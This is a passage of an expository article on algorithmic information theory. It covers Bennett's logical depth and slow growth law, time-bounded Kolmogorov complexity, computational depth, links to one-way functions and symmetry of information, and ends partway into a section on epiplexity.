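Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant, which shifts the significance level for depth. Sunehag shows that if the lengths of shortest programs on two reference machines differ by at most c bits, the depth at level s on one machine lies between the depths at s + c and s − c on the other, provided steps are counted on the same system. With c = 50, the depth of the 1,000-bit string could drop at any significance level from about 860 to 960.

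Running times can change much more. Antunes and colleagues note that two universal machines with almost equally short programs may still differ in speed by any computable function, which would make depth meaningless as a property of the string. Bennett therefore considers only "fast" universal machines. As *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* explains, such a machine must, for instance, print a quoted string in time proportional to its length. Between machines of this kind, depth changes by at most a polynomial. In Bennett's example, one machine needs t^2 + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t. On the slower machine, the two depths of the 1,000-bit string might be about 2^80 and 2^20 instead of 2^40 and 2^10. These are still far apart, but a difference between 2^40 and 2^42 would not be significant.

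No program can compute depth for every string. Proving that x has a depth of at most t requires a program that prints x within t steps and a proof that this program can't be compressed by s bits or more. Chaitin's theorem generally rules out such a proof for large programs. Proving that x is deeper than t is possible in principle. Reading each bit of a program takes a step, so no program longer than t bits can finish in time, which leaves finitely many to check. If x is deeper than t, each one that prints x within t steps has a description at least s bits shorter, and a long enough search will find all these descriptions. Otherwise, the search never ends. Such a search would be impractical even for a string of 1,000 bits.

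A string's depth conveys very little without its significance level s, because a small change in s can change the depth enormously. Antunes and colleagues (2017) studied the largest drop in depth that any n-bit string undergoes when s increases by one. They concluded that this drop grows with n faster than any computable function, but more slowly than the busy beaver function, which here is the longest time that any program of up to n bits runs before it halts.

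The proof uses an averaging argument. When s is close to zero, the depth of a string is the running time of its shortest program. For some n-bit strings, this time exceeds every computable function of n. Otherwise, a computable time limit would be enough to find the shortest program for every x, and K would be computable. When s is slightly more than n, the print program counts for every string, so the depth is at most about n log n. The depth falls over about n one-bit increases in s, so at least one increase accounts for about 1/n of the total drop or more. Even after division by n, the drop exceeds every computable function of n.

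This proof starts by assuming that the shortest program for x is the only incompressible one, a mistake that Vitányi corrected in *Corrigendum to "On the rate of decrease in logical depth"* (2019). A longer program can also be incompressible, for example because it contains random bits that it never uses, and it may be much faster. The depth at a small s can then be far below the running time of the shortest program.

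Vitányi's repair uses reversible Turing machines, which can run backwards from their result to their input. His version prints the program along with x, so the program cannot discard any of its bits. He then extends the result to ordinary machines in a few lines, but does not revisit the fast incompressible programs that caused the trouble. The conclusion holds without this step. By Bennett's theorem, the initial segments of the halting table are deeper than any computable limit at a fixed significance level. They can therefore replace the strings at the start of the averaging argument, and the rest of the proof works unchanged.

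## The slow growth law: depth costs time

Bennett wanted a measure of organization that no quick process could raise by much. He proved that logical depth meets this requirement with his slow growth law, which states that a fast process has only a small probability of turning a shallow string into a deep one. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, illustrates this with a flask of sterile nutrient solution. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the solution to turn into a bacterial culture on its own, but a great deal of organization would have to appear at once. A single bacterium dropped into the flask brings nearly all of that organization with it, and its descendants add little because copying is quick. Copying a string, or padding it with zeros or random digits, also hardly changes its depth.

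### Bennett's theorem and its proof

Take a string x and two significance levels, s1 and a higher one, s2. Let q be a program whose bits come from coin tosses. It runs on x for T(q, x) steps and prints U(q, x). Bennett's 1988 paper proves that the probability of

D_s2(U(q, x)) > D_s1(x) + T(q, x) + c′

is below 2^(−(s2−s1)+c), where c and c′ depend only on the universal machine. In words, the output is very unlikely to be deeper than the input by more than the time q spent on it, if we demand s2 − s1 more bits of evidence for the output's depth than for the input's.

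The law has to allow exceptions because coin tosses can produce a deep string quickly by chance. The 1,000-bit string of the previous section has a depth of 2^40 steps, but its 1,010-bit print program finishes in a microsecond, and coin tosses produce that program with probability 2^(−1010).

Bennett's proof combines q with a program that prints x. By the definition of depth, some program p prints x in D_s1(x) steps and is compressible by fewer than s1 bits. Let r be a short instruction to run p and then run q on the result. The combined program rpq prints U(q, x) in D_s1(x) + T(q, x) + c′ steps, where c′ is the time needed to pass p's output to q.

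We call q lucky if the depth of its output at level s2 exceeds this running time. For a lucky q, rpq prints the output faster than any program compressible by fewer than s2 bits could. So rpq must be compressible by at least s2 bits, and random bits fed to the universal machine produce the string rpq with probability at least about 2^(s2−|r|−|p|−|q|).

Let μ be the sum of 2^(−|q|) over all lucky programs q, which is the probability that coin tosses produce a lucky program. The probabilities of the corresponding strings rpq add up to at least about μ × 2^(s2−|r|−|p|). Each of these strings contains p, and because p is self-delimiting, a short routine can skip r, detect where p ends and print p. The algorithmic probability of p is therefore at least μ × 2^(s2−|p|), up to a constant factor.

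But p is compressible by fewer than s1 bits, and the algorithmic probability of any string is 2^(−K) up to a constant factor, so p's probability is at most about 2^(s1−|p|). Both bounds can hold only if μ is below 2^(−(s2−s1)+c), where c accounts for the constant factors. If lucky programs were more common than this, together they would make p more compressible than it is.

Suppose x has a depth of one million steps at s1 = 20, q runs for another million, and s2 = 60, so that s2 − s1 = 40. The chance that the output has a depth of more than two million steps, plus c′, at level 60 is below 2^(−40+c). This would be about one in 1.1 trillion if c were zero, and about one in a billion if c were 10. If c is 40 or more, the bound is uninformative, and s2 − s1 must be larger. This is a limitation for short strings. After a talk on depth, Bennett told a questioner that the simple algorithms implicit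 in the proof typically take a few thousand bits to program, and that messages should be longer than this for depth to be reasonably robust.

A program can raise Kolmogorov complexity as fast as it can print coin tosses. The tosses don't help it raise depth, because the slow growth law already covers programs made entirely of random bits.

For a fixed program, the law holds without any exception. A particular program of l bits comes up in coin tosses with probability 2^(−l). If it were lucky, 2^(−l) would have to be below 2^(−(s2−s1)+c), so s2 − s1 would have to be less than l + c. Demanding l + c more bits of significance for the output therefore rules out luck:

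D_(s+l+c)(U(q, x)) ≤ D_s(x) + T(q, x) + c′.

### What the law implies for a self-rewriting program

Bennett's theorem does not mention programs that rewrite themselves, so what follows is an inference from it. Let P_0 be a closed program that prints P_1, which prints P_2, and so on. A fixed routine can start from P_0 and carry out n rounds of this if it also receives the number n. Routine and number together make a program of about log n + 2 log log n bits plus a constant. If the whole run takes T steps, then

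D_(s + log n + 2 log log n + c)(P_n) ≤ D_s(P_0) + T + c′.

The loss of significance is about 17 bits plus the constant for a thousand generations, and about 40 bits plus the constant for a billion. The loss is this small because the routine runs all the generations as one computation. Applying the law to each generation separately would add the constant to the loss every time. If the constant were 50 bits, the loss over a thousand generations would be 50,000 bits instead of about 67.

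The number of generations enters this bound the same way it enters the information ceiling, which is K(P_0) plus about log n, but this bound also depends on T. Suppose each of the thousand generations runs for a day at a billion steps a second. The last can contain about 17 bits more than the first, plus a constant, but it could be almost 10^17 steps deeper. Running each generation for ten days instead raises the depth limit tenfold without changing the information limit.

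Bennett imagines a history of the earth with a deterministic pseudorandom choice in place of every chance event. The organisms and artifacts of that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, yet they would be about as deep as the real ones.

The lost significance cannot be ignored, even when it is only a few bits. Antunes and colleagues showed that a single bit of significance changes the depth of some strings enormously, and a self-rewriting program could reach such a string just by counting. De Blanc's machine, which copies itself and adds 1 to a model number, goes through every string of m bits within 2^(m+1) generations, writing each after a leading 1. One of these strings is the first m entries of the halting table. For any fixed significance level and large enough m, that string is deeper than 2^(2^m) steps, but the machine reaches it in fewer than 2^(3m) steps.

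The law allows for this kind of luck. Reaching that generation raises the significance level by about m bits. A print program for an m-bit string can have only about m bits of redundancy, so the string no longer counts as deep at the higher level. The machine also gains nothing usable, because no general method could pick out the generation with the correct table.

Information does eventually limit depth, through the busy beaver function BB(k), the longest running time of any halting program of up to k bits. The shortest program for a string x has K(x) bits and is almost incompressible, so it is a plausible origin of x at a small significance level. It runs for at most BB(K(x)) steps, so the depth of x at that level is at most BB(K(x)). Antunes and colleagues state the bound in terms of length, with the shortest program for an n-bit string taking at most BB(n + O(log n)) steps.

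For the self-rewriting program, this means P_n can be no deeper than BB(K(P_0) + log n + 2 log log n + c). A fixed K(P_0) puts a ceiling on depth for each n, but no computer could reach it. BB grows faster than any computable function, because with a computable upper bound we could solve the halting problem by running each program for that many steps and concluding that any program still running will never stop. Even a program of a few hundred bits can count to 2^1000 before it halts, so in practice the limit on a closed program's depth is the time it has to run.

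### How to make a deep string

The law gives only an upper bound on depth, and a program can run for a year without producing anything deep. Bennett points out that an upper bound is usually easy to get by simulating a process in t steps and applying the law. A lower bound is harder because it requires showing that no equally simple cause could have produced the same result more quickly.

One construction does guarantee a lower bound, using diagonalization, which means building an object to differ from everything on a list. For a given length N, the algorithm simulates every computation that takes fewer than 2^N steps. It then prints the first N-bit string that these computations produce with a total probability below 2^(−N/2). Such a string must exist because the probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so at most 2^(N/2) of the 2^N candidates can have a probability of 2^(−N/2)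 or more.

The string is deep because fast programs rarely produce it, while the algorithm is a short program that does. Specifying the algorithm and N takes about log N + c bits, so the string's full algorithmic probability is at least about 2^(−log N − c). The string is therefore 2^N steps deep with about N/2 − log N − c bits of confidence. If N is 10,000 and c is 2,000, the confidence is nearly 3,000 bits.

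The algorithm may have to simulate about 2^(2^N) programs, because a computation of up to 2^N steps can read up to 2^N bits of program. Its running time is therefore exponential in the depth it achieves, whereas under the slow growth law a string of depth t could appear after about t steps. Bennett calls an actual run of the algorithm "utterly nonphysical".

Iterating a pseudorandom function would be far cheaper. This is a fast function whose outputs no fast test can tell from random values. Suppose f turns 10,000-bit strings into other 10,000-bit strings, and each application takes about a million steps. Start from 10,000 zeros and apply f to its own output a million times. The whole run takes about 10^12 steps, or under 20 minutes at a billion steps a second. If the code for f and the instructions for the run fit into 2,000 bits, the result has a 2,000-bit description. Without a shortcut,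 any much faster program would have to quote nearly all of the result, and so would be compressible by about 8,000 bits. The result would then be about 10^12 steps deep. (The output of a pseudorandom generator, by contrast, is shallow when the generator needs only one fast pass to produce it.)

This depends on there being no shortcut for applying the function repeatedly. A million applications of "add 3", for example, can be replaced by adding three million in one step. Cryptographers believe that some functions have no such shortcut, but nobody has proved it for a function of the required kind. Bennett argues that if cryptographically strong pseudorandom functions exist, programs can produce deep objects in time polynomial in the depth, using memory that grows only as a power of the depth's logarithm.

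The missing proof is connected to an open question in complexity theory, whether P equals PSPACE. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and PSPACE is the class solvable with polynomial memory. A machine with N bits of memory can run for about 2^N steps before it must repeat a state. If P equaled PSPACE, a computer could predict the result of every such run in time polynomial in N, so no run could produce anything of exponential depth. Most complexity theorists think the two classes differ. Until someone proves this, nobody can exhibit a system that provably generates depth more than polynomial in the memory it uses.

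Depth can also fall. Bennett describes a row of cells that change color by a fixed, reversible rule. If the row starts in a simple pattern, its depth at first grows steadily with running time. After about as long as the row would take to return to its starting state, the pattern is shallow again. It then retains so little evidence of its long history that a nearly incompressible program can print it quickly. A self-rewriting program with fixed memory could lose depth in the same way if it kept overwriting its results.

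### Why relative depth does not add up

A string y is deep relative to a string r if every nearly shortest program that computes y from r is slow. Relative depth is the natural measure for someone who already has r. Bennett gives an example in which the step from A to C is deep even though the steps from A to B and from B to C are both shallow.

Let r again be the record of coin tosses, and let y be the string that has a 1 wherever r differs from the 1,000-bit string x. The empty string is shallow relative to r, because a program only has to discard r to produce it. And y is shallow relative to the empty string, because on its own it is as random as r.

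But y is deep relative to r. Given r, the shortest program for y runs the slow program for x and compares the result with r. A fast program would have to contain about 1,000 bits that r and the 100-bit program already determine, so it could be compressed by about 900 bits. Going through the empty string hides this depth because discarding r also removes the evidence that y is related to it.

The chain does not break the slow growth law, because its second step needs 1,000 bits of quoted material. A closed program has no source for these bits, and coin tosses would produce the right ones with probability 2^(−1000). The example does show that the last generation can be deep relative to the first even when each generation is shallow relative to its predecessor. The bound for self-rewriting programs therefore treats all the generations as one computation from P_0.

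### Infinite sequences

Mathematicians have studied depth most thoroughly for infinite sequences of bits, because the significance level and the unknown constants drop out in that setting. Let K^t be the length of the shortest program that prints a string within the time limit t, which may depend on the string's length. Bienvenu and Porter (2024), in *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, call a sequence strongly deep if, for every computable t, the difference between K^t and K for its first n bits grows without bound as n increases. This difference is the redundancy that can't be removed within the time limit.

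Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz point out in *Computational Depth and Reducibility* that the halting table, read as an infinite sequence, is strongly deep even though its first n bits contain only about log n bits of information.

In this setting, the slow growth law has no exceptions. If X is strongly deep and a program computes X from Y within a time limit that is computable in advance, then Y is also strongly deep. Bienvenu and Porter give a short proof. A sequence is strongly deep exactly when, for every computable rule p that assigns probabilities, the ratio of the algorithmic probability of the sequence's first n bits to their probability under p grows without bound. Suppose F is the function that turns beginnings of Y into beginnings of X. Any rule p on inputs gives a rule q on outputs, where the probability of each output is the sum of p over all the inputs that lead to it. Because the probabilities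 still add up correctly, the ratio for q at F(y) is at most a constant times the ratio for p at y, where y is a beginning of Y. Since X is strongly deep, the ratio for q grows without bound, so the ratio for p must too.

The same proof covers a stricter property, order-depth, which requires the difference between K^t and K to grow at least as fast as some computable, unbounded function. A version of the law also holds for certain sets of sequences. Bienvenu and Porter consider sets for which a program can eventually reject any sequence that doesn't belong. They call such a set deep if the probability that a coin-tossing program prints the first n bits of some member falls towards zero at a computable rate, and they prove that every member of a deep set is strongly deep. One example is the set of consistent completions of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A completion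 assigns true or false to every statement of arithmetic without contradicting the axioms.

Bienvenu and Porter also prove that a program given unlimited coin tosses has probability zero of computing a strongly deep sequence, however long it takes over each bit. Strong depth requires more than any computable time limit allows. The result does not settle whether a program can keep producing finite strings of ever greater depth.

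Bennett also defined a sequence as weakly deep if no program can compute it from a random sequence within a time limit computable in advance. Every strongly deep sequence is weakly deep, but some weakly deep sequences are not strongly deep, and the two kinds differ greatly in how common they are. Coin tosses produce a weakly deep sequence with probability zero. But Juedes and colleagues showed that if two players take turns adding bits to a sequence, the second can always force the result to be weakly deep but not strongly deep. A program supplied with coin tosses can also compute weakly deep sequences with positive probability, provided that no computable limit applies to its running time. Bienvenu and Porter obtain two other natural definitions of depth by replacing K with related measures designed for sequences, and both turn out to be equivalent to weak depth.

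Strong depth compares a computable time limit with no limit, which makes it uncomputable. Doty and Moser, in *Feasible Depth*, define two versions for weaker machines. In one, a sequence is deep if a decompressor with more internal states can reconstruct it from a much shorter input. In the other, a sequence is deep if a predictor allowed a longer polynomial running time can predict it better. Each version has its own slow growth law. For decompressors, the law covers only transformations that lose no information, meaning that the output and the machine's final state together identify the input. Doty and Moser point out that some earlier polynomial-time definitions of depth do not obey a slow growth law, so replacing Bennett's definition with one that is easier to compute can lose the guarantee that depth takes time to produce.

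## Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity and computational depth

Bennett's depth fixes a number of bits, the significance level, and asks how much time a string then needs. Other measures fix the time, or charge for it, and give the answer in bits. The basic one is time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity,

K^t(x) = the length of the shortest program p such that U(p) = x within t steps.

K^t never rises as t grows, and it reaches K(x) once the shortest program has time to finish. Papers usually set t as a function of the string's length n, such as n^2, which is about 2^20 for a 1,000-bit string. Unlike K, K^t is computable, because an algorithm can run every program no longer than one that spells out x in full for t steps and keep the shortest that prints x. For a 1,000-bit string, this takes more than 2^1000 runs, and no known method is much faster on every string.

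A high K^t is not evidence of work, since a record of coin tosses has a high K^t at every t. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, therefore subtract the part that no amount of time would remove:

computational depth of x at time t = K^t(x) − K(x).

The computational depth of x, K^t(x) − K(x), is how many bits shorter the shortest program for x can be when the time limit t is removed. It is uncomputable because K is, but for any longer time limit u, K^t(x) − K^u(x) is a computable lower bound on it.

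Levin complexity charges for time instead of limiting it:

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log T(p) over all programs p that print x,

where T(p) is the running time of p. (The t in Kt is part of the name and doesn't stand for a number.) Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, illustrate it with prime numbers. The fastest known deterministic method for producing a prime of exactly n bits takes about 2^(n/2) steps. A program that contains this method and the number n is very short, so the prime it prints has a Kt of at most about n/2, or 500 for a 1,000-bit prime. Conversely, if every length n has a prime with a Kt of at most λ, an algorithm that tries short programs for suitable numbers of steps will find one in about 2^λ steps. A better bound on Kt and a faster algorithm are the same discovery.

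### Storing or recomputing the 1,000-bit string

The 1,000-bit string x of the earlier sections has a 100-bit program that takes 2^40 steps and a 1,010-bit print program that takes 2^10 steps. At t = 2^20 only the print program finishes, so K^t(x) is 1,010 and the computational depth is 910. At t = 2^40 the short program finishes too, so K^t(x) is 100 and the depth is 0. Kt(x) is 140, the smaller of 100 + 40 for the short program and 1,010 + 10 for the print program.

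Suppose someone has to decide whether to store the string or only its short program. K^t is the storage they need to deliver the string within t steps. At a billion steps a second, they need all 1,010 bits to meet a deadline of 2^20 steps, about a millisecond, but only 100 bits if they can wait 18 minutes. The computational depth of 910 is the extra storage that the short deadline requires. A depth of 0 means that the shortest program already meets the deadline, so waiting longer would save no storage. A record of coin tosses has a depth near 0 at any deadline that leaves time to print it, because no program much shorter than the record can produce it, however long it runs.

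Kt is a poor guide to whether to store x or recompute it. It counts one extra bit of program the same as a doubling of running time, so it favors storing the string only if recomputing it takes more than 2^920 steps. In practice, anyone would use 114 bytes of storage to avoid an 18-minute wait. Kt's weighting makes sense for someone who has neither the string nor the program and is searching for one. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidate programs, which adds as much work as running every candidate for twice as long. A Kt of 140 means that such a search would take around 2^140 steps, even for someone who could recognize x on sight. At a billion steps a second, that is about 10^33 seconds, so anyone who loses both the string and the program should not expect to recover x this way.

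A computation can therefore add a great deal of information as measured by K^t. A 100-bit program ran for 2^40 steps and produced a string that takes 1,010 bits to describe if the description must run within 2^20 steps. The proof that K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c runs two programs in succession, and under a time limit the combined program may not finish in time. For a self-rewriting program P_0, K^t(P_n) can thus exceed K(P_0) + log n by nearly the full length of P_n when t is shorter than the time the generations took. If t is long enough to repeat the whole run, K^t(P_n) is at most the length of P_0 plus about log n, so the information ceiling applies only to an observer with that much time.

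### Counting in bits and counting in steps

Computational depth and one of Bennett's preliminary definitions of logical depth describe the same trade-off between running time and program length. Bennett's definition takes the least running time among programs for a string that are at most s bits longer than the shortest. This depth is at most t exactly when the string's computational depth at t is at most s. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) compares the two and describes computational depth as using time as the independent variable.

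Computational depth is measured in bits and always lies between 0 and about the length of the string, provided t allows enough time to print it. Bennett's depth, by contrast, can change by an incomputable amount when s changes by one. Computational depth can still jump, as when the depth of x falls from 910 at t = 2^40 − 1 to 0 at t = 2^40, so we can infer little from a single value about how long the computation took.

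Computational depth also lacks Bennett's correction for strings with many fast programs. Antunes, Souto and colleagues (2018), in *Depth as Randomness Deficiency*, prove that if Bennett's probability test finds a string t-deep with b bits of confidence, its computational depth at t is at least b, up to a constant, because the shortest fast program alone contributes 2^(−K^t(x)) to the probability of a fast origin. The converse does not hold. The hypothetical string with one slow program of 100 bits and 2^500 fast programs of 600 bits each has a computational depth of 500 at the shorter time, but it is shallow by Bennett's final definition.

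Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, give a reason to think that no such string exists, at least for polynomial time limits. If 2^500 of the 2^600 possible programs print the string, a pseudorandom generator needs seeds of only about 100 bits to produce at least one of them. The generator and the right seed then form a fast program whose length is about 100 bits plus a term of order log n. Their proof that a suitable generator exists assumes that some problem solvable in exponential time needs exponentially large circuits (networks of logic gates built separately for each input length), even if the circuits can include gates that answer certain hard search questions. This is unproven, but most complexity theorists find assumptions of this kind plausible.

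Many strings are deep in the new sense, but computing them from their short descriptions takes a long time. Antunes and colleagues show that for any ε between 0 and 1, at least 2^(εn) strings of length n have a computational depth of at least (1 − ε)n − c log n at a time limit of 2^n steps. Their proof lists the n-bit strings that no program of n − 2 bits or fewer prints within that time, which are more than half of all n-bit strings. Each of the first 2^(εn) strings on the list can be described by its position, which takes about εn bits, but no program shorter than n − 1 bits prints it within the time limit. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, at least 2^100 strings need a program of at least 999 bits to be printed within 2^1000 steps, but only about 100 bits, plus the logarithmic term, when there is no time limit.

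Bennett proved his slow growth law for logical depth unconditionally, but the analogous law for the simpler notion of computational depth is conditional. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) proves under standard hardness assumptions that no efficient process can increase the computational depth of a string, and shows that some such assumption is necessary.

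### Problems that are easy on average

Computational depth turns out to determine how slow an algorithm can be on its worst inputs if it is fast on typical ones. In 1986 Levin defined what it means for a running time T to be polynomial on average when inputs follow a probability distribution μ. For some ε > 0, the sum

Σ (T(x)^ε / |x|) μ(x), taken over all inputs x,

must be finite. Some inputs may take extremely long, but they must be correspondingly rare.

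Consider the distribution that gives each input x a probability of 2^(−K^t(x)), so that inputs with short, fast programs are common. (The probabilities may add up to less than 1, which does no harm.) Antunes and colleagues prove that T is polynomial on average under this distribution if and only if

T(x) ≤ 2^(O(K^t(x) − K(x) + log |x|)).

In words, the running time is at most a polynomial in the length of the input times an exponential in its computational depth.

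One half of the proof is short. If T(x) = 2^(K^t(x) − K(x)), then T(x) · 2^(−K^t(x)) = 2^(−K(x)), which sums to at most 1 over all strings. The polynomial factor causes no difficulty.

For the other half, take the roughly 2^r inputs of length n on which the algorithm runs for about 2^i steps and for which K^t is j. A program with no time limit can list them all, so each has Kolmogorov complexity at most r + O(log n). Together they contribute about 2^r × 2^(εi) × 2^(−j) / n to Levin's sum, which has to stay bounded. So εi is at most j − r + O(log n), and j − r is at most the computational depth of each input plus O(log n).

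An algorithm of this kind can therefore be slow only on deep inputs, and must be fast on random inputs and on simple ones that a short program can print quickly. If the constant in the exponent were 1, a depth of 30 bits would allow a slowdown by a factor of about a billion.

The distribution may represent every distribution that matters in practice, even though it looks artificial. A distribution is samplable if a fast randomized program can draw inputs from it. Antunes and Fortnow prove, under the same assumption about circuits, that a string with probability δ under a samplable distribution has a fast program of at most log(1/δ) + O(log n) bits. Therefore, a problem is easy on average under every samplable distribution if and only if, for every polynomial time limit p, some algorithm solves it in time 2^(O(K^p(x) − K(x) + log |x|)).

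Lu and Oliveira present a version, proved with Marius Zimand, that needs no assumption. It replaces K^t with a probabilistic measure, pK^t, in which the sender and receiver both see the same long string of coin tosses. pK^t(x) is the least k such that, for at least two-thirds of the possible strings of tosses, some k-bit program that can read the tosses prints x within t steps. The shared tosses replace the pseudorandom generator required before, so the link between probability and description length holds unconditionally. The theorem has the same form as before, with pK^t(x) − K(x) as the depth.

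Researchers have also used these ideas to study whether NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, could be easy on average yet hard in the worst case. If K(x) in the exponent could be replaced with pK^u(x) for a longer time limit u, then only the bits saved between t and u would count. For an n-bit string, pK can fall by only about n bits in total as the time limit grows. Repeatedly raising the limit to a fixed power takes it from a polynomial in n to about 2^(n/log n) in on the order of log n stages, so in at least one stage pK falls by at most about n/log n bits. Using this approach, which Shuichi Hirahara introduced in 2021, Lu and Oliveira report that if NP is easy on average in a suitably strong sense, a randomized algorithm can solve every NP problem in time 2^(O(n/log n)) even in the worst case, whereas trying all solutions could take 2^n.

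### One-way functions exist if K^t is hard to compute

A one-way function is fast to compute but infeasible to invert on most outputs. Almost all modern cryptography depends on such functions, but nobody has proved that any exist. In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average, for a fixed polynomial t. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm is wrong on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings. Lu and Oliveira count the result among the most striking uses of time-bounded complexity.

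The problem can only be mildly hard, and the difficulty is in computing the value exactly. Few strings are compressible, so an algorithm that always answers "n" is within a few bits of the right value on more than 99% of strings.

To get a one-way function from the hardness of K^t, let f take a number l and a program of l bits, run the program for t steps, and return l together with the output. Anyone who could invert f could compute K^t(x) by looking for an input that gives (1, x), then (2, x), and so on, until an attempt succeeded. Every n-bit string has a program of at most about n bits, so f produces it on a random input with probability not much smaller than 2^(−n). An inverter that rarely fails on the outputs of f would therefore rarely fail on random strings, and could be used to compute K^t for most of them. The converse builds a pseudorandom generator from a one-way function and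 shows that an algorithm for K^t could distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings.

### Why information stops being symmetric

For ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, describing two n-bit strings together costs as much as describing one and then the other with its help:

K(x, y) = K(y) + K(x|y), up to a term of the order of log n.

Since the order of x and y makes no difference, x contains as much information about y as y does about x, a law called symmetry of information. The proof relies on exhaustive search, so the same proof does not work when computation time is limited.

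If one-way permutations exist, symmetry of information fails for K^t. Let f be a one-way function that permutes the n-bit strings, choose x at random and let y = f(x). A program for x can quickly compute y as well, so K^t(x, y) is about n. On its own, y is also random and needs about n bits. If symmetry of information held for K^t, then K^t(x|y) would have to be of the order of log n. But there are only polynomially many programs of that length, so trying them all would quickly recover x from y, and f would not be one-way.

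In *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations*, Hu, Manor and Oliveira (2026) trace results of this kind to work by Luc Longpré and others in the 1990s, which also showed that if the law fails for K^t, then P and NP differ. Most researchers expect the law to fail, but nobody has proved this, and a proof would settle the P versus NP question. A proof that the law holds would rule out one-way functions. In *Resource Bounded Symmetry of Information Revisited*, Lee and Romashchenko (2005) showed that related versions fail relative to some oracles, which are sources of ready-made answers that every program can consult. This rules out some methods of proving the law but does not refute it. Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023) proved that one-way functions exist if and only if a probabilistic version of the law fails on average for pairs of strings that some efficient program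 can generate.

Detlef Ronneburger proved in 2004 that symmetry of information fails for Levin's Kt. Let x be the first n-bit string with Kt(x) ≥ n, and let y be the first with Kt(y|x) ≥ n. A program can find each by brute force in about n × 2^n steps, running every program of l < n bits for 2^(n−l) steps and taking the first n-bit string that none of them prints. A single short program can find both, so Kt(x, y) is only n plus a term of the order of log n, but Kt(x) + Kt(y|x) is at least 2n. For n = 1,000, Kt(x, y) is little more than 1,000 bits, while the sum is at least 2,000. The gap arises because Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Doing two equally long computations in one program adds only one bit to that logarithm, whereas two separate descriptions each include it in full.

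The argument fails for rKt, the version of Kt for programs that toss coins and print x with probability at least two-thirds. A randomized search may print a different hard string on each run, so it doesn't describe any particular one. Hu and colleagues show that if the law held for rKt with an error of at most a power of log n, a fairly fast algorithm could estimate rKt. Each string x would have a nearly optimal program that runs fairly quickly and has a very short description given x, so an algorithm could list the candidates and test them. But Igor Oliveira proved in 2019 that no algorithm that fast can estimate rKt, so the law fails with an error that small. It might still hold with a larger error, such as a small power of n.

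For every constant C, Hu and colleagues describe an efficient way to generate pairs of strings for which, at infinitely many lengths, the law fails by at least C log n with small but not negligible probability. One-way functions would follow if a single generator worked for every C, but in their construction the time to generate a pair depends on C. *One-Way Functions and pKt Complexity*, an earlier paper by Hirahara, Lu and Oliveira, considers the law for pKt, another randomized relative of Kt. If a worst-case failure of that law always implied an average-case failure, one-way functions would follow from a plausible assumption about worst-case hardness alone. At present, proving that they exist requires an assumption about average-case hardness.

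In *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) study programs that may also guess. Such a program describes x if at least one guess leads it to output x and every other guess leads it to output x or report failure. The one-way function is then no longer a counterexample, because a short program can guess x and check that f(x) = y. They prove that the law holds on average for two randomized measures of this type. They expect it to fail in the worst case, because otherwise the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of ever harder problem classes above NP, would collapse to a low level. Most complexity theorists believe it does not collapse.

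### What an inference gains

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who works on measuring intelligence, has used Levin's Kt to measure what an inference gains. Given the 100-bit program p for the 1,000-bit string x, K(x|p) is only a constant. The conditional version of Levin's measure, Kt(x|p), also adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps in the run. The run takes 2^40 steps, so Kt(x|p) is about 40 bits plus a constant. Kt would be close to its minimum for a conclusion that followed from p almost at once.

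For a self-rewriting program whose whole run takes T steps, the same quantity has a modest bound:

Kt(P_n|P_0) ≤ log T + log n + 2 log log n + c.

For a thousand generations that each run for a day at a billion steps a second, this is about 74 bits plus a constant, including 57 bits for time. Running each generation ten times as long adds just over three bits. K^t gives a very different figure for the same run, because someone who needs P_n at once may have to store every bit of it. The small Kt value also makes the task look easier than it is, since anyone with only P_0 and no shortcut must repeat nearly 10^17 steps to obtain P_n.

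## Epiplexity: the structure a time-limited observer can learn

The output of a pseudorandom generator has a short, fast program and therefore a low K^t, but it looks random to anyone without the seed. K^t also counts unpredictable bits and learnable patterns together. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed two measures that depend on what an observer with limited time can learn from the data. Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, is the amount of structure that observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy is the amount of information that still looks random. They argue that, for this observer, a computation can create information.

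### Splitting data into structure and noise

Both measures apply to a random variable X whose values are n-bit strings, such as a dataset drawn from some source. A program P is a T-time probabilistic model if, within T(n) steps, it can calculate the probability it gives to any n-bit string and use random bits to draw a string with exactly those probabilities, which must add up to 1.

A two-part code first sends the model and then sends the data in a code based on the model. A string with probability P(x) takes about log 1/P(x) bits, so the expected total is

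|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and E is the average over X. Let P* be the T-time model with the smallest total, choosing the shortest program if there is a tie. Then

S_T(X) = |P*| is the epiplexity of X, and

H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)] is its time-bounded entropy.

Suppose X is a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A model that treats the coin as fair uses a million bits to encode the data. Storing the figure 0.9 makes the program a few bits longer and reduces the data to about 469,000 bits, so the best model includes it. The epiplexity is tiny, and the time-bounded entropy is about 469,000 bits. A longer program is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds, so the best model may store more detail for a million tosses than for a thousand.

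### A 256-bit seed stretched to a million bits

Let a generator turn a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | A million fair coin tosses | A million bits from the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 1,000,000 | 256 |
| K^t, if t allows one run of the generator | about 1,000,000 | about 256 plus a constant |
| Time-bounded entropy | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
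| Epiplexity | a constant | almost a constant |

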